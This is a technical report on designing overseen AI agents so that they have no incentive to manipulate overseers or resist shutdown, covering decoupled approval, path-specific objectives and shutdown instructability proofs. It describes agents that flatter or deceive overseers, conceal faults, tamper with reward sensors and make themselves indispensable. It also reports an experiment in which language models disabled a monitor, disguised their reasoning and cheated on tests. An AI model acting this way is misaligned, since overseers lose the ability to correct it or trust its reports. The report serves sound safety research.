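In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues consider an overseer who scores an agent's actions during training. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks the overseer to score the other, $k$. Training then makes $k$ more or less likely according to its score. This removes the edge from an action to the score that training uses to judge that action.

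As an example made up for this report, suppose honest work deserves a score of 1 and flattery deserves 0, but flattery makes the overseer add 10 to the score of whichever action they are judging. In ordinary training, honest work scores 1 and flattery scores 10. With decoupled approval, if the agent flatters half the time, flattery adds an average of 5 to the scores of both actions. Honest work then averages 6 and flattery averages 5, so training favours honest work.

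In general, let $\delta(k)$ be the score that the queried action deserves and $c$ the distortion that results from the action taken. The average training update is

$$\mathbb E[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] = \mathbb E[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] + \mathbb E[c]\;\mathbb E[\nabla\log\pi(k)],$$

where $\nabla\log\pi(k)$ is the change to the policy that makes $k$ more likely. The expectation splits in this way because the agent draws the two actions independently. The last factor is zero, since making one action more likely makes others less likely, and the distortion therefore cancels out on average.

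This argument requires the distortion to be the same for every query. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it raises the scores for that action in particular. If flattery added 10 only to the score for flattery, and an agent flattered half the time, flattery would average 5 and work only 1. If the agent flattered less than one time in ten, the average for flattery would fall below 1 and training would again favour work. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee could extend to cases where self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but leave the proof to future work. Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder, because the overseer must judge an action without seeing its consequences.

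An agent may also act now to influence how the overseer scores it later, for example by writing easy tests for its own future work. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes this incentive by training each action only on its immediate reward and the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The paper proves that the agent then has no control incentive on any later state or reward. The agent still has a control incentive on its current approval, so it can gain by persuading the overseer that a bad plan is good. The overseer must also give approval before seeing the results, because a score based on results would restore the path in the graph that creates the incentive. The method also reduces performance, because the agent misses good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee.

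### Indifference to a shutdown request

When an overseer can request a shutdown, a designer can cut the edge from the agent's earlier decisions to the request. *Utility indifference* does this by giving the agent compensating reward if the request comes. The agent then makes its earlier decisions as if no request could come, so it has no reason to prepare for one and may build other agents that will not shut down. *Causal indifference* instead evaluates each policy in two imagined worlds, one with a shutdown request and one without, and adds the results. The agent can't change how much each world counts, but it has a reason to be ready to obey a request. Cutting the link between the request and the agent's reward would remove that reason too.

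Neither method gives the agent a reason to keep the overseer informed. In an example from Carey and Everitt, a human wants to shut an agent down half the time, but may fail to request it if the agent manipulates them. Manipulation also benefits the agent in a way unrelated to the request. Under either kind of indifference, the agent manipulates the human and then obeys whatever request it receives. The human's average utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the agent had shut down.

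### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt offer a general method that includes most of these as special cases. They call part of the agent's surroundings *delicate* if it is both *subtle*, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for it, and *manipulable*, meaning deliberate action can easily make it worse. Users' political beliefs are an example, because nobody can write down which beliefs a recommender should give them, and a recommender that tried to change them could do harm. An overseer's beliefs about an agent are similar.

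A state can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no acceptable ranking of its possible values, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe one. The state may include the mechanism that delivers the reward, so an agent that altered the mechanism might escape the penalty for doing so. The law may forbid the reward, as when a trading agent would profit by moving a market price. Or the designers may want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without considering the political consequences.

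The method divides the state at each step into a delicate part $Z$ and a robust part $S$. A *path-specific objective* counts the effects of an action on utility except those that pass through $Z$. To evaluate an action $a$, the designer does the following:

1. Choose a default action $\bar a$ and assume a policy $\pi$ for the agent's later decisions.
2. Work out the values that the delicate state would take after the default action, written $\mathbf Z_{\bar a}$.
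3. Run the model with action $a$, but keep the delicate state at those values, and add up the utility.

The objective is then, apart from a constant that does not affect which action is best,

$$\mathcal U_{\pi,\,\mathbf Z_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ stands for the random inputs to the model. On the graph, this removes the edges into the delicate state from the agent's action and from the robust state. Cutting only the edge from the action would not be enough. If the agent's work is part of $S$ and the overseer reacts to that work, the agent could still influence the overseer through it. Once both kinds of edge are gone, no directed path leads from the action to the delicate state, so the agent has no control incentive on it.

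An agent trained with a path-specific objective doesn't try to keep the delicate state constant either. It is indifferent to whether the overseer hears a piece of news, whereas an agent penalised for every change in the overseer's beliefs might gain by keeping the news from the overseer.

#### Choosing the default

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate state would have evolved. For example, if an agent works with an overseer for a month, the delicate state could be the overseer's trust in the agent.

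- A *policy baseline* simulates what would have happened under a policy that the designers already trust, such as a month of plain factual reports. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how the delicate state usually changes. Records might show, for example, that overseers gradually come to trust most software.
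- A *fixed state* assumes that the overseer's trust stays as it was at the start. This is reasonable if the designers expect little change.

Whichever they choose, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

In these terms, a frozen model of a user is a fixed state, and a counterfactual reward uses a policy baseline. Decoupled approval does too, but it takes the agent's own current policy as the default and draws a separate action from it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that standard proofs that training converges do not apply if the default depends on the current policy. Uesato and colleagues prove that one of their algorithms converges, under their assumption about distortions.

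#### Why experiments are not enough

Experiments alone usually cannot measure a path-specific effect that extends over more than one step. The difficulty arises when a variable affects utility both along a path that counts and along one that does not. Suppose the agent's work affects its reward directly, and the overseer also reacts to the work. The designer needs to know what reward the agent would get if the work resulted from $a$ but the overseer reacted to the work that would have resulted from $\bar a$. No experiment can produce both versions of the work in the same run.

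An example of this report's own shows how much can depend on this. A piece of work comes out in one of two formats, each equally likely whatever the agent does. The overseer comes to expect whichever format they see, and the agent earns 1 if the format matches the expectation. There are two possible explanations of how the format arises:

- Chance alone determines the format, so it would have been the same after either action. The path-specific objective for the new action is then 1, because the new format always matches the expectation that the default would have produced.
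- The new action always produces the opposite of the format that the default would have produced. The objective is then 0.

Every experiment gives the same results under both explanations, because each format appears half the time after either action and the overseer always comes to expect the format they see. A designer who built a simulator could tell the two explanations apart by replaying the same random inputs with a different action. Outside a simulator, the designer has to make assumptions. A wrong assumption can give the agent a poor objective, but it does not restore the control incentive as long as the estimate does not depend on what the agent does.

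### The reporting example with the path cut

This difficulty does not arise in the reporting example, because the agent makes only one decision. It gets 10 for continuing, 0 if stopped after reporting "fault" and −20 if stopped after reporting "fine". Both the example and the following analysis are this report's own.

Suppose the overseer's default decision is to let the agent continue. With the decision fixed at that value, the agent earns 10 for either report, whether or not the machine has a fault. It therefore has no reason to mislead or inform the overseer.

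A small separate reward for accuracy makes the agent prefer an honest report. If a correct report earns 1 extra, the agent receives 11 for honesty and 10 for a false report. Without the cut, the accuracy reward would have to exceed 7, because concealing a fault gains the agent 7 on average when the check finds one fault in ten.

The accuracy reward must be based on information that the agent can't influence. Engineers could plant faults during training and compare the agent's reports with what they planted. If the overseer judged accuracy from the agent's own account, the graph would gain a path from the report through the overseer to the reward.

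The results depend on the default. Here is what the agent earns, without the accuracy reward, when the check finds half of all faults:

| Overseer's decision held at | Fault: "fine" | Fault: "fault" | No fault: "fine" | No fault: "fault" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Let the agent continue | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Its value after a report of "fine" | −5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Its value after a report of "fault" | −20 | 0 | −20 | 0 |

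The agent has no control incentive on the overseer's decision in any row, but its report still affects its utility directly, because the penalty for being stopped depends on the report. If the default report is "fault", the overseer in the model always stops the agent, and the agent does best to report "fault" even when the machine works. The real overseer would then stop every machine, so a default that sounds cautious can make the agent useless. An accuracy reward would have to exceed 20 to prevent this.

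The cut can also leave the overseer worse informed than before, because it removes the agent's incentive to be honest along with its incentive to deceive. When the check finds half of all faults, an agent without the cut reports every fault. Suppose a designer makes the cut with "continue" as the default, and the training also slightly rewards short reports. If "fine" is shorter than a description of a fault, the agent will report "fine" every time, because only the report's length still affects its reward.

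### Overseers whose score is the reward

If the overseer can only stop the agent, the designer can hold the stop decision at its default and still reward the agent for its task. The problem is harder when the overseer scores the agent in training, because the score is the reward. Holding the score at a default value would give every action the same score, so the agent would learn nothing.

The designer must therefore keep the path from the agent's work to the score and cut only the paths through other things that affect the score, such as the overseer's mood, standards or tools. Frozen models, counterfactual rewards and decoupled approval all do this. None of them stops an agent from making bad work look good, because that influence travels along the path the designer has to keep. Uesato and colleagues assume that the overseer's undistorted scores are accurate. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues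 say that their method cannot prevent sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they already believe.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* examines this problem for human evaluators who see only part of what an agent does. It proves that, under certain conditions, training on their feedback always produces agents that deceptively inflate their performance, go to excessive lengths to impress them, or both. Seeing more of the agent's behavior would help these evaluators, as it helps an overseer in a game, but a cut in the graph that protects them from flattery would not.

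An agent may also interfere with the instruments an overseer relies on. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* describes a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. One remedy is to base the reward on the car's belief about its location, which removes the direct edge from the GPS reading to the reward. The car uses that belief to plan, and the belief can account for the bug. But the reward function must interpret the car's beliefs correctly, or the car may gain by entering a state that the reward function misinterprets.

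#### Making feedback more useful than influence

In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (2022), Ward, Toni and Belardinelli leave the path in place and try to ensure that the agent gains nothing from influence. In their example, two teams each consist of a human and an AI agent that learns what its human wants. The humans say which of two vaccines they prefer, and the agents then make either 90 of one type or 50 of each. One agent can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the other team's human hides their preference. The threat changes what the other team's agent learns to make.

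Ward and colleagues propose that agents assume all humans want similar things. Let a human's preference for the first vaccine be a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, so that a batch of $N_1$ and $N_2$ vaccines is worth

$$\theta N_1 + (1-\theta)N_2.$$

Making 50 of each type is always worth 50. Making 90 of the first type is worth $90\theta$, which is higher only if $\theta$ is above 5/9, or 1/18 above an even preference ($\theta = 1/2$). If the two humans prefer different types but their values of $\theta$ differ by less than 1/18, neither preference is strong enough to justify making only one type. The threatening agent can therefore learn from the other human's honest answer which batch is better for its own team, and it would lose that information by making the threat.

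In a comment on Ward's (2022) blog post about the paper, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this works only for a time. Once the agent has learned what its human wants, the other human's answers are no longer useful to it, and it can start to manipulate them. Ward agreed and suggested keeping agents uncertain for longer, for instance by modelling preferences as changing over time. The assumption of similar preferences may also be false. An agent that values a person's answers may interrogate that person, which is also a risk with counterfactual rewards.

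### Side effects, stability and useful persuasion

Removing a control incentive does not prevent side effects. In SmartVault, for example, the graph never had a path to cut, yet the agent still left the overseer unable to tell where the diamond was.

For safety, Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. Similarly, a command that makes users type the names of the files they want to delete prevents accidents but would not stop an intruder.

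An overseer who has time to check each report might be stable in this sense, but one who skims thousands of fluent summaries a day might form false beliefs even if no agent has an incentive to cause them. Nobody can prove that a manipulable state is stable under every possible behaviour, because by definition some behaviour harms it, though a single example can show that a state is unstable. Farquhar and colleagues think assuming stability is more reasonable for systems that already withstand competing pressures, as political preferences do. In their simulated recommender, however, random recommendations were enough to shift users' preferences.

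The side effects can also be systematic. Suppose the posts that most interest a user, given their current views, are also the ones most likely to radicalise them. A recommender that gets no reward for changing the user's views will still choose those posts. Farquhar and colleagues connect this case with *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), which analyses states that carry information about the agent's utility. An agent may influence such a state consistently even though it has no control incentive on it.

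Cutting the path also removes the incentive for good influence. If a tutoring system is rewarded for exam results but its designer treats the student's beliefs as delicate, the system gets no credit for teaching. Likewise, an agent that sees its overseer about to approve a dangerous plan can prevent the harm only by changing the overseer's mind, but a path-specific objective that holds the overseer's decision at its default gives the agent no credit for a warning. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

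A designer could try to divide the overseer's state more finely, counting influence through evidence that the overseer can check and ignoring influence through mood or fatigue. The designer would have to measure each of these, and psychological states are hard to observe. Part of the original problem would also return, because an agent that gains by changing the overseer's mind with evidence has a control incentive on the overseer's beliefs, and so has a reason to present evidence selectively.

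## Proofs about keeping the overseer informed enough to intervene

Removing an agent's incentive to influence its overseer can leave the overseer uninformed. A designer can instead require that the overseer asks for a shutdown when one is needed and that the shutdown happens. Carey and Everitt define this requirement formally and prove its consequences. Their work builds on *corrigibility*, a term that Nate Soares and colleagues introduced in 2015 to describe agents that accept correction, do not manipulate or deceive their programmers, and keep their safety measures working.

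### The shutdown problem

A *shutdown problem* is a model with two agent decisions and a request from the overseer between them. Its diagram contains the path

$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U,$$

possibly with other variables along the way. The agent's first decision $D_1$ can affect whether the overseer requests a shutdown ($H=0$) or not ($H=1$). The agent then makes a second decision $D_2$, which affects whether it shuts down ($S=0$). The utility $U$ belongs to the overseer, and the agent may be pursuing something else entirely. A policy is *beneficial* if the overseer's expected utility is at least 0, the level that counts as neutral.

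The model separates $D_2$ from $S$ because an agent may try to obey and fail. If it has already launched other agents that ignore requests, its own decision to stop does not count as a shutdown.

Carey and Everitt set three conditions. In their notation, $\mathbf o_H$ is what the overseer knows when deciding whether to make the request, and $U_{S=0}$ is the utility the overseer would get if something forced a shutdown.

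- *Obedience*: a request always leads to a shutdown, even in situations where the overseer would not have made one.
$$P(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1$$
- *Vigilance*: the overseer requests a shutdown whenever, on their information, letting the agent continue is worse than stopping it.
$$\mathbb E[U\mid \mathbf o_H] < \mathbb E[U_{S=0}\mid \mathbf o_H] \;\Rightarrow\; H=0$$
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down does no harm on average.
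$$\mathbb E[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$$

An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and its behaviour ensures that the overseer is vigilant. Whether an agent meets this definition therefore depends on the overseer, and the same agent might meet it with an expert but not with a novice.

In their chatbot example, the user is the overseer and is equally likely to enjoy the conversation or dislike it. Left alone, the user requests a shutdown only if they dislike it. A manipulated user does the reverse. The chatbot then either follows the instruction or inverts it. As Carey writes out in his thesis, the user gets 1 if the chatbot continues and they enjoy it, −1 if it continues and they dislike it, and 0 if it shuts down. The chatbot has four simple policies:

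| Policy | User enjoys it | User dislikes it | Average | Obedient | User vigilant |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Respect and obey | No request, continues: 1 | Request, stops: 0 | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Respect and invert | No request, stops: 0 | Request, continues: −1 | −1/2 | No | Yes |
| Manipulate and obey | Request, stops: 0 | No request, continues: −1 | −1/2 | Yes | No |
| Manipulate and invert | Request, continues: 1 | No request, stops: 0 | 1/2 | No | Yes |

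The first and last policies give the user exactly the same results, but only the first is shutdown instructable. Oddly, the manipulated user in the last row counts as vigilant despite asking for the opposite of what they want. This is because the expected utilities in the definition of vigilance assume the chatbot's actual policy, and this chatbot already stops whenever the user dislikes the conversation, so a forced shutdown would never be an improvement.

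### Why the conditions guarantee a benefit

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. Their proof, slightly shortened here, starts by supposing that, given some information $\mathbf o_H$ the overseer might have, a forced shutdown would have a better average outcome than the agent's policy.

1. By vigilance, the overseer then requests a shutdown.
2. By obedience, the agent shuts down.
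3. The agent's policy therefore leads to a shutdown in this situation anyway, so a forced one cannot be better. This contradicts the supposition.

Whatever the overseer knows, then, the policy does at least as well as a forced shutdown. The agent's response to the request comes too late to change what the overseer knew when making it, so averaging over everything they might know gives

$$\mathbb E[U] \ge \mathbb E[U_{S=0}] \ge 0,$$

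where the last step is caution.

The middle rows of the table show chatbots that each fail one of the first two conditions. A chatbot that respects the user but inverts the request lacks obedience, and one that manipulates the user and then obeys lacks vigilance. The user gets −1/2 in both cases.

An agent without caution can make itself indispensable. For example, it might convert a company's records into a format that only it can read, so that keeping it running leaves the company at −3 and shutting it down leaves the company at −5. The agent would obey a request to shut down, and the company understands the situation perfectly, but a vigilant company has no reason to make the request and ends up at −3.

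### Deception and manipulation that the definition permits

A cautious agent that ensures vigilance can still avoid shutdown by withholding information, because vigilance depends on what the overseer knows. Carey and Everitt's claim that such an agent cannot avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information is therefore too strong. Suppose a machine has a 30% chance of being faulty and its agent always reports "fine". The overseer gains 1 by running a working machine, loses 1 by running a faulty one, and gets 0 by stopping it. After a report of "fine", running the machine yields 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, so a vigilant overseer need not stop it. The agent meets all three conditions while concealing every fault. If the reports were honest, the overseer could stop the machine whenever it was faulty and would get 0.7 on average.

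If six machines in ten were faulty, running them after an uninformative report would be worth −0.2, so a vigilant overseer would have to stop them all. An overseer can always be vigilant by requesting a shutdown every time. Better information allows fewer requests, but the definition of vigilance does not require it. The definition rules out deception only when the overseer fails to stop an agent that, given what the overseer knows, does more harm than good on average. Similarly, in the 2022 shutdown game, when half of all agents are aligned, an overseer who leaves every helpful agent running is vigilant, although half of those agents are unaligned.

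Carey and Everitt acknowledge that other kinds of manipulation remain possible. An agent might influence the overseer's mood, preferences or instructions about anything except shutdown, as long as it does enough good to compensate. Their example is an agent that cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. An agent could even manipulate someone into being vigilant. To exclude such cases, a definition would have to refer to the agent's intentions, as Soares and colleagues do when they say that an agent must not *attempt* to manipulate its programmers. Carey and Everitt chose a behavioural definition because it is easier to test.

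### Overseers who change their minds

The chatbot that manipulates and inverts serves its user well as long as it is right about what the user wants. Carey and Everitt call such an agent *shutdown aligned*, meaning it stops whenever stopping would be better, whether or not anyone asks. Shutdown alignment combined with caution also guarantees a benefit, and the overseer does not have to watch the agent constantly.

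The two kinds of agent give different results when the overseer's preferences change. Suppose the user comes to resent being ignored, so that a chatbot that continues after being asked to stop now gives them a utility of −1, even if they enjoy the conversation. The manipulating chatbot ignores the request of every user who enjoys the conversation, so the average utility falls from 1/2 to −1/2. The respectful chatbot still gives an average of 1/2, because it never ignores a request.

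The AI safety researcher Alexander Turner proposed *non-obstruction* in 2020 as the underlying reason for wanting corrigible agents. An agent is non-obstructive for a given set of changes in what people want and how they act on it if, for each of those changes, running the agent is at least as good for them as forcing it to shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for all changes that preserve vigilance.

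One direction follows from the proof above. Obedience does not depend on what the overseer wants, and the changes in preference preserve vigilance by assumption, so the agent still does at least as well as a forced shutdown. For the other direction, Carey and Everitt suppose that vigilance or obedience fails, and construct a change in preference that makes the resulting loss as large as they like. If the overseer sometimes fails to request a needed shutdown, the new preferences make continuing in those cases a huge loss. If the agent would sometimes disobey, the new preferences make disobedience a huge loss, and the overseer's behaviour changes so that a request arrives when the agent would disobey it.

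This is why obedience covers requests that the overseer never makes. An agent that would ignore requests made at night does no harm if nobody makes one then, but it obstructs the overseer as soon as the overseer starts making them.

The theorem covers only changes that preserve vigilance, which excludes an important case. An overseer who likes an agent and has never needed to stop it counts as vigilant even if they pay it no attention, but they would no longer be vigilant if they came to dislike it and still paid no attention. Non-obstruction also does not require caution, so an indispensable agent can be non-obstructive.

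### Two routes to control

One way to build such an agent is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the overseer's values and acts on them, as the robot in the off-switch game does. Carey and Everitt show that this method produces a shutdown aligned agent if four conditions hold: the agent can work out the overseer's values from what it observes, it knows everything else the overseer knows, it controls whether it shuts down, and the overseer never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

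Uncertainty about the overseer's values can help. If the agent can learn what the overseer wants only from an accurate request, it must keep the request accurate and follow it to stop in the right cases. But a value-learning agent has no such reason to keep the request accurate if it thinks it can work out what the overseer wants from a distorted one. In the chatbot example, the agent would be indifferent between respecting the user and obeying the request, or manipulating the user and doing the opposite of the request, since both are worth 1/2.

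Another of their examples shows how this can go wrong. An operator wants one of three actions, and the agent has two theories about how manipulation would affect the operator's report. The agent estimates that its best policy is to manipulate the operator and then decode the report using the more probable theory. If the other theory is true, this policy is worth an average of −2/3 to the operator. Leaving the operator alone and following the report would be worth 2/3 under either theory.

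The other route is *constrained optimisation*. The agent pursues any task reward $R$, but may choose only among policies that are obedient and cautious and ensure vigilance:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb E^\pi[R] \quad\text{subject to the three conditions.}$$

If any policy meets the conditions, this method finds a shutdown instructable one, because the constraints restate the definition. However, vigilance and caution both refer to the overseer's true utility. Carey and Everitt admit that a designer who had that utility function could tell the agent to maximise it, and that corrigibility was supposed to protect people from mistakes in specifying it.

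The constraints require less than a full account of someone's values. For vigilance, the designer must know whether stopping is better than continuing, given the overseer's information, but not by how much. A mistake in this comparison would still invalidate the guarantee. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes, such as training the agent to describe the consequences of its plans, having AI advisers debate those plans, and penalising irreversible actions. None of these has been shown to ensure vigilance with probability 1, as the theorem requires. Obedience does not depend on values, but it requires a definition of shutdown, which is hard to give for a system that runs an electricity network or has handed its work to other agents.

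### When the agent knows things the overseer does not

In a simpler version of the file-deletion game by Garber and colleagues, only the human knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether its code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code again pays 0, and running it pays both players:

| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
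|---|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits and says nothing, the human does best to approve the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The best joint plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and wait only when the code is modern, which raises the average to 7/4. This plan is good for the human but not obedient, because the human has no chance to stop the legacy code. By Carey and Everitt's theorem, it would become an obstruction if what the human wants changed in a certain way. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, so the plan with the highest payoff may not be desirable.

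The conflict disappears if the assistant can tell the human which type of code it has. The human can then approve only the two combinations with positive payoffs, for an average payoff of 2, and the assistant loses nothing by always waiting. Garber and colleagues prove that any assistant that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer to the human without loss. But they also construct games with partial communication in which allowing the assistant one more possible message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. Giving the assistant less information can also make it wait less.

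*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) avoids these reversals by rewarding waiting itself. The agent's utility has five parts, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain in the task can make up for acting without approval. The agent therefore waits regardless of what it and the overseer know. In the file-deletion game without messages, it would accept an average payoff of 1 instead of 7/4.

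In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and that the case for accepting this loss rests on assumptions that still need support. In the file-deletion game, the loss is 3/4 if the assistant can't explain itself and zero if it can.

### Obedience without an informed overseer

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent. An assistant could always wait and tell the truth while a careless human approves one harmful action after another, and a different assistant could disable its off switch and then do only good. This is consistent with Carey and Everitt's theorem, because the careless human is not vigilant. Once Nayebi assumes vigilance and caution, the benefit follows from that theorem.

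Carey and Everitt require the agent's behaviour to ensure that the human is vigilant, whereas Nayebi assumes that the human is. Nayebi criticises their framework for relying on an explicit human utility function, but assuming vigilance relies on the same function. The reward for truthfulness gives the agent no reason to keep the human informed, because an agent that says nothing makes no false statements and so receives the reward in full. The agent's only reason to volunteer information comes from the task reward, which is the lowest of the five priorities and the one a designer is most likely to get wrong.

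Nayebi's guarantees extend to agents that learn these rewards imperfectly, and the probability of a violation rises at most in proportion to the error. But the relevant error is the largest in any possible situation, which can be large even when average accuracy in training is good. Over many steps, the proof of net benefit also requires a much stronger condition than vigilance, namely that the lowest possible task utility is at least as high as the most that a single step can yield.

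Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from almost any goal and alters it so that the agent accepts shutdowns and other changes to its goal. The method first gives the agent a free option to refuse a change. Let $a_0$ be an action taken while refusing changes and $a_1$ the same action taken while accepting them. The new reward for either version is

$$Q(s, a_0) + \delta\cdot \mathbf 1[\text{accepts}],$$

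where $Q(s,a_0)$ is the total future reward that the original goal would expect from the refusing version in situation $s$, and $\delta$ is a small bonus. The agent maximises only this immediate reward.

Suppose an agent can walk straight to a target past a tile that may trigger a shutdown, or first make a detour to a button that disables the tile. Under the original goal, walking straight there is worth 10 if the agent refuses shutdowns and 5 if it accepts them, and the detour is worth 9. The new reward values each action as if no shutdown could interrupt it, and adds a bonus of 0.1 for accepting shutdowns. Walking straight there and accepting shutdowns is then worth 10.1, more than any other option, so the agent has no reason to take the detour. Hudson offers a proof that the transformed agent performs as well as the original until the first shutdown request, provided that an action has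 the same consequences whichever goal the agent has.

However, the transformation supplies only obedience, one of Carey and Everitt's three conditions. Hudson leaves the other two, vigilance and caution, to the original goal, so a designer who wants them must include them in that goal. The method also does not discourage an agent from preventing requests when doing so has no downside for the agent or helps with the task. In the example where agents trained by utility or causal indifference manipulate a human for an unrelated benefit, a transformed agent would also manipulate the human, then accept whatever request it received.

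An experiment by Hudson with three language models shows a similar split. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the prompt told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to almost none. They still cheated in 92% of cases. The monitor caught nearly all of these cases, but only because it could read the models' reasoning.

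## Whether the diagram fits the system

Every proof about an agent's incentives starts from a diagram and assumes it is right. If the diagram lacks an edge or has one pointing the wrong way, a correct theorem can rule out an incentive that the real system has.

### Wrong edges and missing edges

In an appendix to *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues give pairs of diagrams that imply the same probabilities under every policy but different incentives. In the first pair, a variable affects the agent's utility in only one diagram, and the agent has a control incentive on the variable only in that diagram.

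Records of a system's behavior may not show which causal influence diagram fits it. Suppose an overseer always follows an agent's recommendation, and the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it recommends continuing. The reward might depend on the overseer's decision or on the recommendation, and the records would look the same either way. But the agent has a control incentive on the decision only if the reward depends on the decision. To find out, someone would have to make the overseer overrule a recommendation and see whether the reward matches the decision or the recommendation.

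The diagrams in the second pair differ in the direction of one edge, which changes the response incentives. Suppose an overseer watches an agent exactly when the system keeps a detailed log. The agent can see whether the log is on and behaves well only when it is, because it loses reward if the overseer sees it misbehave. If watching switches on the log, the agent responds to the overseer's watching. If the log instead alerts the overseer to watch, the agent responds only to the log, and an overseer who watched while the log was off would see the agent misbehave.

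Two graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same independencies between variables. The review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) explains that a wrong graph fitted to data predicts just as well as the right one if the two are Markov equivalent. Accurate predictions of an agent's past behaviour therefore do not confirm that the diagram is correct. Value of information is unaffected because it depends only on the probabilities, but control and response incentives also depend on the direction of the arrows.

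A missing edge can make an unsafe design look safe. Suppose an automatic grader scores an agent's monthly reports, giving 5 to an honest report and 4 to a flattering one. The designer's diagram has no path from the overseer's opinion to the score, so it rules out a control incentive on that opinion. If the diagram were right, two honest reports would earn 10 and two flattering ones would earn 8. But the company retrains the grader each month on the overseer's opinions. If the overseer enjoys the first flattering report, the retrained grader gives the second one 8. The two flattering reports then earn 12, and an agent trained to maximise its total score will learn to flatter.

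Value of control gives no warning here, because the missing edge runs from the overseer's opinion to the reward.

### Which nodes are decisions

A modeller can also draw every edge correctly and still be wrong about who is making decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to identify the decision-makers by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

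Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability

$$0.75\cdot 0.9 + 0.25\cdot 0.1 = 0.7,$$

compared with 0.3 for going left.

Each variable has a *mechanism*, the rule that sets its value from its parents. The mechanism of the mouse's choice is its policy, and the mechanism of its position includes how slippery the ice is. Experimenters change a mechanism over many rounds, so that the mouse has time to learn about the change. They then proceed as follows:

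1. Change one mechanism at a time and record which others respond. The mouse's policy responds to changes in both the ice and the usual place of the cheese.
2. Cut the effects of the changed variable and see whether the response remains. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position matters to it only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects to cut, and the mouse still adapts to changes in where the cheese is. Getting the cheese is therefore a utility node.
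3. Cut the effects of the variable whose mechanism responded. If the mouse's choice no longer moves it, its policy stops adapting. This makes the choice a decision node, because its mechanism responds only for the sake of what the choice brings about.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions. Agents must always respond optimally and not switch between equally good policies without a reason. Experimenters must be able to make any variable depend on its parents in any way they like.

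Few experiments on human overseers could meet these conditions, but the test still helps a modeller decide how to draw an overseer in the diagram. Suppose overseers learn that unaligned agents have become more common. If they change their rule for requesting a shutdown, the request should be a decision node. If they keep following the same checklist, a chance node is adequate.

Whether something counts as an agent can depend on how much of the system the modeller includes. If someone rewires a heater to cool the room, the thermostat will not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. By the same reasoning, an automatic monitor with fixed rules is a chance node on its own, but it forms a decision-maker together with a team that revises it after each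 incident.

The procedure gives wrong results when its assumptions fail. It merges a human and a robot that share a utility into one agent, so it would not separate the two players in the file-deletion games of Garber and colleagues. It also misses decisions that affect the decision-maker's utility only because others anticipate them. For example, an overseer may fine an agent for damage it has already done. The fine does not undo the damage, but a policy of fining agents may prevent such damage. The procedure would label the fine a chance node instead of a decision node.

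The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If a diagram leaves out the overseer's request but includes the shutdown that follows from it, the shutdown will look like the decision.

#### Dependencies that a diagram does not show

Kenton and colleagues use mechanisms to re-examine the recommender that earns reward for the clicks a frozen user model predicts. Whether this design removes the incentive to control users' opinions depends on how the designers built the user model.

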